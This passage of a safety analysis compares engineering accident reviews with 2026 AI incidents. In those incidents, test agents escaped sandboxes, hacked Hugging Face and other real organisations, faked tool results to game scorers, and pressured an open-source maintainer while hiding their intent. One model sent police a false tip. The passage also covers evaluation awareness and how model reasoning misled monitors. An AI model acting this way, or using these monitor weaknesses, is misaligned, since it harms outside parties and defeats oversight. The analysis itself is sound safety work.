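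Other events cast doubt on the whole assessment, including a model with at least five times as much reinforcement learning (training by reward) as the previous one, or a gain in reasoning ability equal to three months of progress at the pace of early 2025. Because the company measures the fivefold limit from the most recent covered model, three successive models could each use four times as much as the last, a 64-fold increase in total, without reaching the limit. The limit on reasoning ability prevents this drift better because the company measures it from Opus 4.6 itself.

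These rules do exclude some models. In the 2025 pilot, Anthropic used a similar list and decided that its assessment of Opus 4 also covered Opus 4.1, but not Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a comparable rule. Developers can sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A developer may call a new model "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model" for one type of severe risk at a time. This exempts the developer from some requirements, such as having independent outsiders evaluate the new model for that risk.

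A reference model must have passed the code's full risk assessment or have been on the market before the code appeared in July 2025. The developer must know the model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risk is unacceptable. The new model must not create materially different ways for the harm to happen. It must score no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially add to the risk. It must also have no known difference from the reference in design, tendencies, uses or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk.

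The limit on benchmark scores makes this rule stricter than Anthropic's continuity argument, which the company applies to models more capable than their predecessors. Mythos Preview could hardly have qualified with Opus 4.6 as its reference. But the code requires neither a minimum amount of use nor a record of failures, so an AI model could become a reference with hardly any record. The EU's railway rules, by contrast, require a reference system to have proved acceptably safe in use. Benchmarks also mostly measure what a model can do, so two models with equal scores may differ in what they tend to do. The rule deals with such a difference only if somebody knows about it.

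### How far continuity can be trusted

The best argument for using one model's record to support a claim about the next is that dangerous abilities should arrive in stages. A model that could pursue a hidden goal flawlessly would probably come after models that tried and gave themselves away. When Anthropic instructed Opus 4 to carry out a secret side task, the model could not keep from mentioning it in its written reasoning. When testers tried to provoke Opus 4.5 into scheming, it was still poor at doing so subtly. If the next model is only slightly better at this, it is unlikely to deceive every tester and every user from its first day.

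Anthropic's researchers have trained misaligned models on purpose, and found it difficult to give them consistent, well-hidden goals by making small changes to their normal methods. In one exercise, they needed heavy-handed training to instil such a goal, and then intensive further training to stop the model from readily confessing it. This supports the claim that a slightly different training run will not accidentally produce a skilled saboteur. However, the researchers worked mainly with models much weaker than Mythos Preview, and Anthropic concedes that this significantly limits what the results show about it.

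It can therefore be reasonable to start by assuming that the next model will resemble the last, but further evidence has to confirm this. Redwood Research comments that assessments like Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview are not yet critical, because models of this level seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe "on priors", judging by what people believed before the tests. If so, much of the present confidence comes from general expectations about current models, and it will shrink as models improve.

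An argument from an earlier model's record fails when the new model can hide its behaviour well enough that people would miss the warning signs they noticed before. It also fails when the new model gets access that no earlier model had, or when something in its training changes its goals without changing its apparent abilities. Anthropic mentions deliberate tampering with the training data as one example of such a change.

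Similarity between models can even make their records more misleading. If a flaw in the training method gives every model the same rare fault, each clean record makes the next model look safer although the fault remains. Trouble-free flights would have given the same false assurance about the 787's generator counters.

A short record of the new model avoids the question of whether it resembles earlier ones, as in METR's reasoning about Opus 4.6. But Anthropic normally uses its models inside the company before it releases them, and its own research systems are among the places where sabotage could do the most damage. Employees have some days or weeks to become familiar with a new model before most of them rely on it. Anthropic does not plan to release Model 2, so there will be no public record of its use, and any warning will have to come from the company's own monitoring.

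## Which of the known errors have appeared at frontier AI companies?

Company monitoring missed several serious failures in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic both found that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Anthropic also found that its filters against biological weapons had not covered some of its traffic for eleven months.

Both companies have published reports on what went wrong, and these can be compared with the accident reviews. But outsiders led the Nimrod and 737 MAX reviews, while the AI companies have mostly investigated themselves. One of the eight recurring errors may therefore have occurred even if their reports don't mention it.

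### How OpenAI's test models broke into Hugging Face

OpenAI measures its models' hacking skills by having them attack software inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. One such test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. OpenAI runs the test without some of its products' safeguards so that it can measure a model's full hacking ability.

In July 2026, models taking this test reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI traces the events back to May. (An agent is a copy of a model that works on a task by itself, using tools.)

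| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet from training runs that did not allow it | An OpenAI team noticed some of this at around that time |
| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's internal network during a test | After an alert, staff traced the activity to the test and advised that it need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded an internal service they had taken control of | Staff rebuilt the service, blocked the known weaknesses and restarted the tests |
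| 8 July | Reached the internet again | – |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | – |
| 16–17 July | – | Hugging Face announced a break-in, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data were affected |
| 19–20 July | Attacked more of OpenAI's own systems | After another alert, OpenAI stopped the tests and realised that its agents were the intruders |

The decision of 27 June is understandable, since signs of hacking are normal during a hacking test. The restart on 7 July is harder to defend, and it closely matches the error of warnings that change nothing. Staff had repaired the service, but the main model in the test had been in training during the weeks when agents were using that service to leave each other messages and reach the internet. OpenAI later found that the model's training had rewarded similar behaviour. The repair could not change what the model had learned, just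 as replacing the duct on the Nimrod would not have made it any cooler. Agents reached the internet again within about a day of the restart.

OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the response in early July did not know about the agents' message board or grasp its significance. The staff who handled the June alert had already linked the activity to the message board. As at Cruise, information that some people had did not reach those who most needed it.

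The incident also involved two safeguards failing from a common cause. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but the agents all depended on the same internal service for software, and they defeated both kinds of isolation by misusing it. OpenAI now says safeguards must be independent of one another.

### What METR and Redwood Research found

OpenAI let two METR employees and Redwood Research's chief scientist study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board. But of the 533 active on it while the attack was growing, over 90% quickly took part.

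OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents had found a way to produce the answers within hours. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could trick it into accepting those answers.

Agents faked tool results in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, about 7%. The fakes the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, and the agents' written reasoning was about fooling the scorer, not people. They still matter for safety arguments because a record of what a model did is useful evidence only if the model cannot alter it.

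The investigation partly matches the error of using reviewers who depend on the organisation they review. OpenAI chose the period to examine, could remove any non-public information, and did not let the investigators assess its safeguards or its response. The three investigators spent six days at the company and had far more material than they could read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models in the attack and accounted for about 5% of the agents. The investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

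Unlike the reviewers of the Nimrod safety case, the investigators told readers all this. They also took no payment, and said that apart from the removals marked in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to go further, for example by removing parts of a model's training data to see how its behaviour changes.

### OpenAI's defence

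OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. But people knew about each of these beforehand. The test's creators had estimated that 30–40% of the target programs could not be attacked in the intended way. OpenAI had deliberately trained its research model to be persistent, and one of its teams had seen the messages in May. The danger came from the combination, as it did with the three design changes on the Nimrod.

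In OpenAI's tests, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these impossible tasks made up 93% of those that came up on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

OpenAI also points out that its products have safeguards that the test models lacked. In preliminary experiments, running the models with a product's standard instructions and software cut their tendency to attack outside systems by more than 99%. This is reassuring for customers, but it is little evidence about the setting where the failure happened, in which developers remove such safeguards on purpose. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI has not published the exact instructions it gave the agents.

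The company has shut down the research model and is adding separate layers of isolation around its tests. It has also extended its automatic monitoring of models' written reasoning. In June, staff needed a reason to stop the test. Now, if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but the company expanded the monitoring after studying this incident, so a different kind of incident would test it better. According to a letter published by the Office of Representative Casar, a member of the US Congress, OpenAI has also held back its largest planned training run while it validates its safeguards.

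### Anthropic's hacking tests

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic looked for similar cases in its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of these runs, Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. The six runs made up three incidents:

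- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that had the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs it recognised that the company was real, but carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's systems.
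- An unreleased research model broke into a company's online application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic's partner Irregular had built the test environments. Both companies believed these had no internet connection, and Anthropic told the models so, but someone had left the connection open. Neither company had checked carefully enough to notice. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence.

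This partly matches the error of changing a system without reanalysing it. In April, Anthropic had begun a company-wide effort to strengthen its security, partly because its models had become so capable. It moved about 150 product engineers to this and related work but overlooked tests, especially those run in other companies' environments. Anthropic does not say in its report whether anyone had considered what a stronger model could do if one of these environments was not sealed.

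In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Claude had treated the real systems as part of a simulation, which Anthropic considered arguably reasonable. The company also said that the affected organisations it had reached had not detected anything themselves, and that the safeguards in its products would have blocked the attacks.

In September, Anthropic withdrew the first part of this defence because it had relied too much on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. Anthropic now thinks the models interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and were willing to risk harm to complete their task.

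The models' own explanations can also mislead automatic monitors. When Anthropic tested some of its new monitors on the incidents, they missed the Mythos 5 attack because they accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. This is another possible common cause of failure, since the same reasoning that allowed the attack would also have stopped the monitor from detecting it.

Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed the risk of misbehaviour this severe. None of them had included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave conflicting signs of whether it was a simulation or the real world. This is a clear case of evidence from a different setting. The audits may have been accurate for the situations they covered, like the nail test on a 787 battery whose case was not grounded.

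The September report also disclosed a fourth incident, in which an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a real target in January 2026. The first review had left out some transcripts because nobody realised those runs also had internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

In February, Anthropic argued that it would probably have seen warning signs if its earlier models had dangerous goals. By then, a version of Opus 4.6 had already broken into real systems, and nobody at the company had realised it. This weakens the continuity argument's premise that somebody would have noticed. It does not show that the conclusion was wrong, because Anthropic found no sign that the models in these incidents had goals beyond their assigned tasks.

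### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic paused its hacking tests and some of its higher-risk training. It has since added a monitor that can block a model's attempt to leave a test environment. Outside testers must now check that an environment is sealed and its tasks are solvable, and tell the model explicitly what is off limits.

Anthropic also agreed to an investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks. METR can look at transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees can share confidential information with it. These terms are broader than those OpenAI gave its investigators. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that both companies have slowed or paused some training and releases, but neither is stopping.

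### A false tip to the police

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented witness statement about a real unsolved murder. Anthropic had told the model to think up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and one page had a form for tips. The police system marked the message as spam, so nobody investigated it.

A list of prohibitions, like a list of failure modes, covers only what its writers thought of. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, create accounts, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to fill in forms.

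Anthropic disclosed the tip on 9 October, along with cases in which Claude had exploited flaws in outside servers or worked around restrictions to get data that cost money. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal tests until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. In August it had made isolation the default only for hacking tests, so it seems to have drawn too narrow a lesson from the July incidents.

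### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic's argument about known biological weapons relies on filters that block dangerous conversations. In August the company disclosed that these filters had not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges.

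A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging, so there was no record to alert anyone to the problem. This is the clearest example of a common-cause failure among the AI incidents. The log in Ladkin's temperature sensor had the same weakness.

In February, Anthropic said its risk report considered "the whole picture" of its models and safeguards, but the report did not cover these platforms. The Nimrod safety case contained a similar mistake, since it assumed fire protection in an area that had none. Anthropic's omission only partly matches the error of closing hazards on paper, because the company overlooked the platforms rather than examining and approving them. It has since corrected its February rating.

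Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have increased real-world risk. It had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything people had written on the platforms in that period, and the model flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the 62, plus 30 of the deliberate attempts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly good evidence, although it depends on Sonnet 5 having flagged the right conversations. Anthropic also says that finding the gap makes it more likely that other similar problems exist.

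### How well do the errors match?

| Error | Closest AI example | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that change nothing | OpenAI restarted its tests after repairing one service | Close |
| Common cause of failure | One setting disabled Anthropic's filters and their logs | Close |
| Evidence from elsewhere | Anthropic's audits included nothing like the tests that went wrong | Close |
| Dependent reviewers | OpenAI limited what outside investigators could examine and publish | Partial |
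| Change without reanalysis | Anthropic strengthened its security but overlooked outside test environments | Partial |
| Hazards closed on paper | Anthropic's staff dismissed valid warnings about training tasks | Partial |
| Untested assumption about people | Anthropic relied on other companies to vet contractors | Weak |
| Safety presumed | Anthropic let a model act on random websites with a short list of prohibitions | Weak |

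The training tasks in the table are ones a model can cheat on or cannot solve honestly. Anthropic's monitors flagged such tasks, but in some cases human reviewers wrongly dismissed the warnings as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in use. Anthropic suspects that flawed tasks contributed to the July incidents. To test this, it trained a model on 80 of them, and in simulations the model attacked outside systems and tampered with its own scoring. The match is partial because Anthropic has not said how many warnings its reviewers dismissed or why.

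Anthropic has also acted on such warnings. In February it discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after noticing signs of cheating. In April it froze its training tasks for about a month and meanwhile flagged more than 10% of the tasks for repair.

A second example of a dependent reviewer is Mythos 5, which Anthropic asked to review a draft of the August risk report. The review took 24 minutes and began by disclosing a conflict of interest, since a Claude model was reviewing an assessment of Claude models. It still criticised one part of the draft as "more reassuring than the full record supports", and Anthropic published the criticism. Anthropic was more forthcoming than BAE Systems was about the Nimrod's open hazards, but it made the reviewer and controlled what it could see. The Next Web notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside audit of the risk reports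 but had not done so.

One of the two errors with no clear AI example yet is relying on untested assumptions about human behaviour. Boeing's assessment of MCAS assumed that pilots would respond correctly within seconds, and neither AI company has described a safety argument that depended so directly on such an assumption. The nearest case is the vetting of contractors. Anthropic found that many of the companies responsible for vetting could not have kept out malicious applicants, and a few contractors did exploit a flaw to use models without permission. But Anthropic's February report had not relied on this vetting, because it did not consider the contractor platforms.

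It is also hard to show that anyone at these companies assumed a system was safe and treated the safety analysis as a formality. Haddon-Cave could show this for the Nimrod because he examined how people had worked and what they believed. The AI companies' reports focus on what the models did and which safeguards failed.

### Failures that nobody noticed

The most common problem in the AI incidents, which is not among the eight errors, was that the companies took a long time to learn that something had gone wrong.

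| Failure | When it began | When the company learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 |
| Claude breaks into real systems during tests | January 2026 | July and August 2026 |
| Claude sends the police a false tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September 2026 |
| Anthropic's filters do not run | May 2025 | April 2026 |

(The date on which Anthropic found the tip comes from Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026).)

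The six engineering failures could not stay hidden, because a crash or a fire is obvious. An AI model can do harm that looks like ordinary computer activity, and even the victims may not notice it. The industrial standards' condition that users must detect and record failures is therefore harder to meet for AI. It is also more important, because a company that doesn't monitor for failures can mistake the absence of recorded failures for a good record.

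It is not known whether there were earlier warnings in Anthropic's case. The letter published by Representative Casar's office repeats the question of whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had seen unusual network traffic before 23 July, and who was responsible for reviewing the logs. Anthropic's first reply had not answered it. Other developers may have similar gaps, but The Next Web found that none of Anthropic's rivals had published anything comparable about their own safeguards.

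## What is different when the system can recognise a test?

Anthropic's audits missed the conduct behind the 2026 incidents because they did not include the right conditions, and the company has since added some of those conditions to its tests. For an aircraft part, that would largely solve the problem. Testing before service assumes that a system will behave the same way in use as in the test if the conditions match.

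An AI model may act differently just because its situation looks like a test. Researchers call it evaluation awareness when a model recognises or suspects that it is being tested. A tester who copies every known condition of use may still leave a clue, such as an oddly worded email, and cannot be sure which clues the model responds to.

An aircraft part can't recognise a test unless somebody builds in that ability, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars. US regulators announced in 2015 that the cars' software recognised an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the full emission controls only during the test. Volkswagen's engineers had written that rule, so anyone with the source code could have found it. An AI model can learn what tests look like during its training, without anybody writing such a rule.

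### How often do models suspect a test?

In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such an evaluation tests whether a model respects the limits it has been given, rather than what it can do.

The figure for Mythos 5, released in June, had been far lower. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and read their written reasoning. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs. But when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers mentioned alignment. The question may have prompted the idea, so 45% probably overstates how often the model suspected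 an alignment test during the exercise, but 2% could be too low if it sometimes suspected one without writing it down.

A model's suspicions can make a test understate or overstate the danger. If it suspects an alignment test, it may behave better than it would in use. The test can overstate the danger when a model thinks its surroundings are simulated but doesn't suspect an alignment test, because it may then see no harm in attacking them. Anthropic found strong signs of this second effect when it simulated its own incidents. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, and in every one of those harmful runs it had called something fake. In about three-quarters of the harmful runs, it treated the whole environment as a simulation. In the rest, it accepted that the computers were real but took the people to be bots or actors.

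### The July 2026 incident at AISI

In July 2026 AISI had seven models try to break into simulated computer networks in 122 runs. It left internet access on so that the models could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In ten runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, a model acted against real people or organisations. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. The tenth was with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

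In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and created fake accounts to press one of them into accepting the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Another agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

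This went on from 25 to 28 July, when AISI's security staff noticed data leaving through an anonymity network. They stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI had no system designed to monitor the test as it ran. "You just don't test without monitoring," Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American.

AISI admits that it had accepted the risk of open internet access for weaker models and was too slow to revisit that judgement as models improved. Even an organisation whose job is to find such problems made the error of changing a system without reanalysing its risks. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task look impossible within the rules, but the models sometimes misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve it within the rules.

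### Would the model have stopped if it had known the target was real?

During the attack, Mythos 5 called the people it targeted "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI tested whether this belief explained its conduct. In a long task, software periodically replaces the model's history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, removed misleading words such as "sim", and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue in a simulation with no internet connection.

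The added facts did not lower the attack rate. With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. Yet when asked directly with only about four in place, it usually answered that attacking would harm a real person and was out of bounds. An explicit prohibition worked much better than the facts. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model continued in three of 25 runs.

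Anthropic did similar experiments on the incident in which Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. At one decision point, adding hints that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which the model acknowledged this possibility from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of runs with or without the hints. A single line stating unambiguously that the computer it was contacting was live on the public internet stopped the original plan every time, but in 22% of those runs the model looked for a simulated way to publish the package.

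These results seem to conflict, because some of AISI's additions were also explicit. The difference may be how recently the model had read them. Anthropic found that a reminder of the task's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of runs when it came immediately before the decision, but in only 40% when it came three steps earlier. AISI's additions were in a summary, which was further back after every step the model took. If so, a warning at the start of a 30-hour task may have little effect by the end.

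Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company it knew to be real, and further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference to its behaviour. A notice that access was forbidden cut the share of runs in which the model touched the company's system from 69% to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero. So a safety argument cannot assume that a model will hold back once it knows real people are involved.

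### Rates for each model

AISI and Anthropic later tested other models in simulations. AISI ran 100 exercises to measure how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Anthropic's hacking exercise had no permitted solution. Anthropic counted the runs in which the model faked an identity, planted something malicious, deceived a person or broke into an outsider's system. It also gave the models ordinary programming work that they could not finish without probing or breaking out of their sandbox.

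| Model | AISI: tried to deliver malicious code | Anthropic: severe harm in a hacking exercise | Anthropic: tried to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | – | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 31% | 15% |
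| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | – | – |

Mythos 5 was the worst in both sets of hacking exercises, but for Mythos 5.1 the two results differ by a factor of about 100. Part of the gap arises because the teams counted different things, and Anthropic's testing software is also designed to provoke misconduct. A safety argument therefore can't use either figure as the rate to expect in use.

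The newer Claude models did better than Mythos 5, but Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether they were better behaved or just better at spotting the test. These models suspected an alignment test much more often, and that suspicion generally led them not to attack. Recognising a test can also cast doubt on a bad result. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra attacked more often than OpenAI's earlier models. But in 89% of runs it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated, so it might behave differently on the real internet.

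Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misconduct in a test as important evidence even if the model describes the situation as a simulation. This seems right, because models also mistake real work for a simulation. OpenAI found signs of this mistake in 0.76% of the real work its models did inside the company.

### What could testers do about it?

The obvious answer is to make tests more realistic. AISI is trying to do this after leaving GPT-6 Astra out of its replays of the July incident because the model too often recognised the simulation. Anthropic has found it difficult to build a convincing environment, partly because another AI model writes the messages that are supposed to come from people. The real internet would be convincing, but using it allowed Mythos 5 to attack real people in July. Testers can check whether a test was convincing by asking the model afterwards what it thought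 was happening, though it might not answer honestly. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when Anthropic told it that the operators would not read them, and in 13% otherwise.

Developers can also collect evidence by monitoring use inside the company, where the tasks are real. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before using Mythos Preview widely as an agent internally. The most concerning behaviour appeared only after that review, during monitored use. The institute concludes that developers should rely more on staged introduction and live monitoring than on tests before deployment.

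Staged use only helps if the monitors work. One of the monitors that Mythos 5's reasoning misled flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, but about 50% once Anthropic had removed the reasoning. Removing the reasoning is not a general solution, because the same monitor would probably have missed the attack by Anthropic's unreleased research model if that model had not written about the harm it was causing. A company could run one monitor with the reasoning and another without it, though this would cause more false alarms.

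A third approach is to look inside the model. Anthropic has a tool that translates a model's internal activity into a paragraph of ordinary language. In the log of the Mythos 5 incident, the model explicitly called its environment simulated at 234 points. At 44 of them, the tool's description indicated that the environment was real. This could mean that the model had doubts it did not write down, but the tool's descriptions sometimes contain made-up details, and Anthropic considers the result inconclusive. Researchers could rely on such readings only after testing the tool on many cases in which they already know what the model has recognised.

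Monitored use is the most promising of these because it does not depend on fooling the model. It also exposes the company's own systems before anyone knows how the model behaves.

### Any task, but only for a few months

Even a model that never recognised a test would be harder to test than a boiler sensor. An engineer can list the conditions in the sensor's operational profile, such as a range of temperatures, some power cuts and perhaps salt air. A general-purpose model may translate a letter in one run and administer a company's servers in the next, and nobody can list all the situations it will be used in.

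Results from one kind of task may also be a poor guide to behaviour in another. In Anthropic's tests, Sonnet 4.6 was the most likely to try to leave its sandbox during ordinary programming, while Mythos 5.1 never tried. But in the hacking exercise, Mythos 5.1 did more severe harm than Sonnet 4.6. A developer who had used either test to predict the results of the other would have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

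There is also little time to learn how a particular model behaves. METR measures a model's capability by how long a skilled human would need to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. In November 2026 it estimated that this task length was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold in a year. At that rate, it would grow almost fivefold in the 248 days that a 787's generator counter takes to overflow. On 23 October, AISI published its analysis of the July attack, which is fast for an accident investigation, but by then Anthropic had produced Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.2 followed in November.

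### Logs, copies and replays

Investigators of AI incidents have some advantages. The Nimrod inquiry lacked most of the wreckage, but Anthropic had a log of everything Mythos 5 did and wrote during its incident, and published the log so that others could check the analysis. This advantage depends on keeping logs, which Anthropic failed to do on its contractor platforms.

Unlike an airline crew, the model can be copied, so investigators can also question identical copies of it. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result from the incident separately, without the history. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, whereas the model had clearly done so for about 1% during the incident. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but something about the situation made it read the evidence differently.

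Replays can show how lucky a near miss was. Anthropic's research model broke off its attack when it recognised a real company, but when Anthropic restarted it repeatedly from that moment, it backed off within ten steps in only 5.5% of the replays. The RAF could not run a similar test after a Nimrod leaked fuel without catching fire, because it could not repeat the same sortie a few hundred times to find out how often the leak would cause a fire.

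Developers can even go back and retrain the system. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. It released the version without these exercises because employees found it more usable and the safety tests showed only a small difference. After the incidents, the company resumed training from a midway point with a wider set of such exercises. The new version averaged 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10 for how badly a model twists evidence to suit its task, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Anthropic now says that leaving the exercises out was a mistake.

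These experiments also have weaknesses. The replays are simulations, which a model may recognise. Many start after the model has begun to misbehave, which may make it more likely to continue. Both teams relied on Claude models to classify most of the results.

Complete records don't guarantee an explanation either. The Ariane 5 investigators traced the rocket's loss to one unprotected number conversion. Anthropic had the logs, the model and its whole training history, but found no definite root cause for the way Mythos 5 reasoned.
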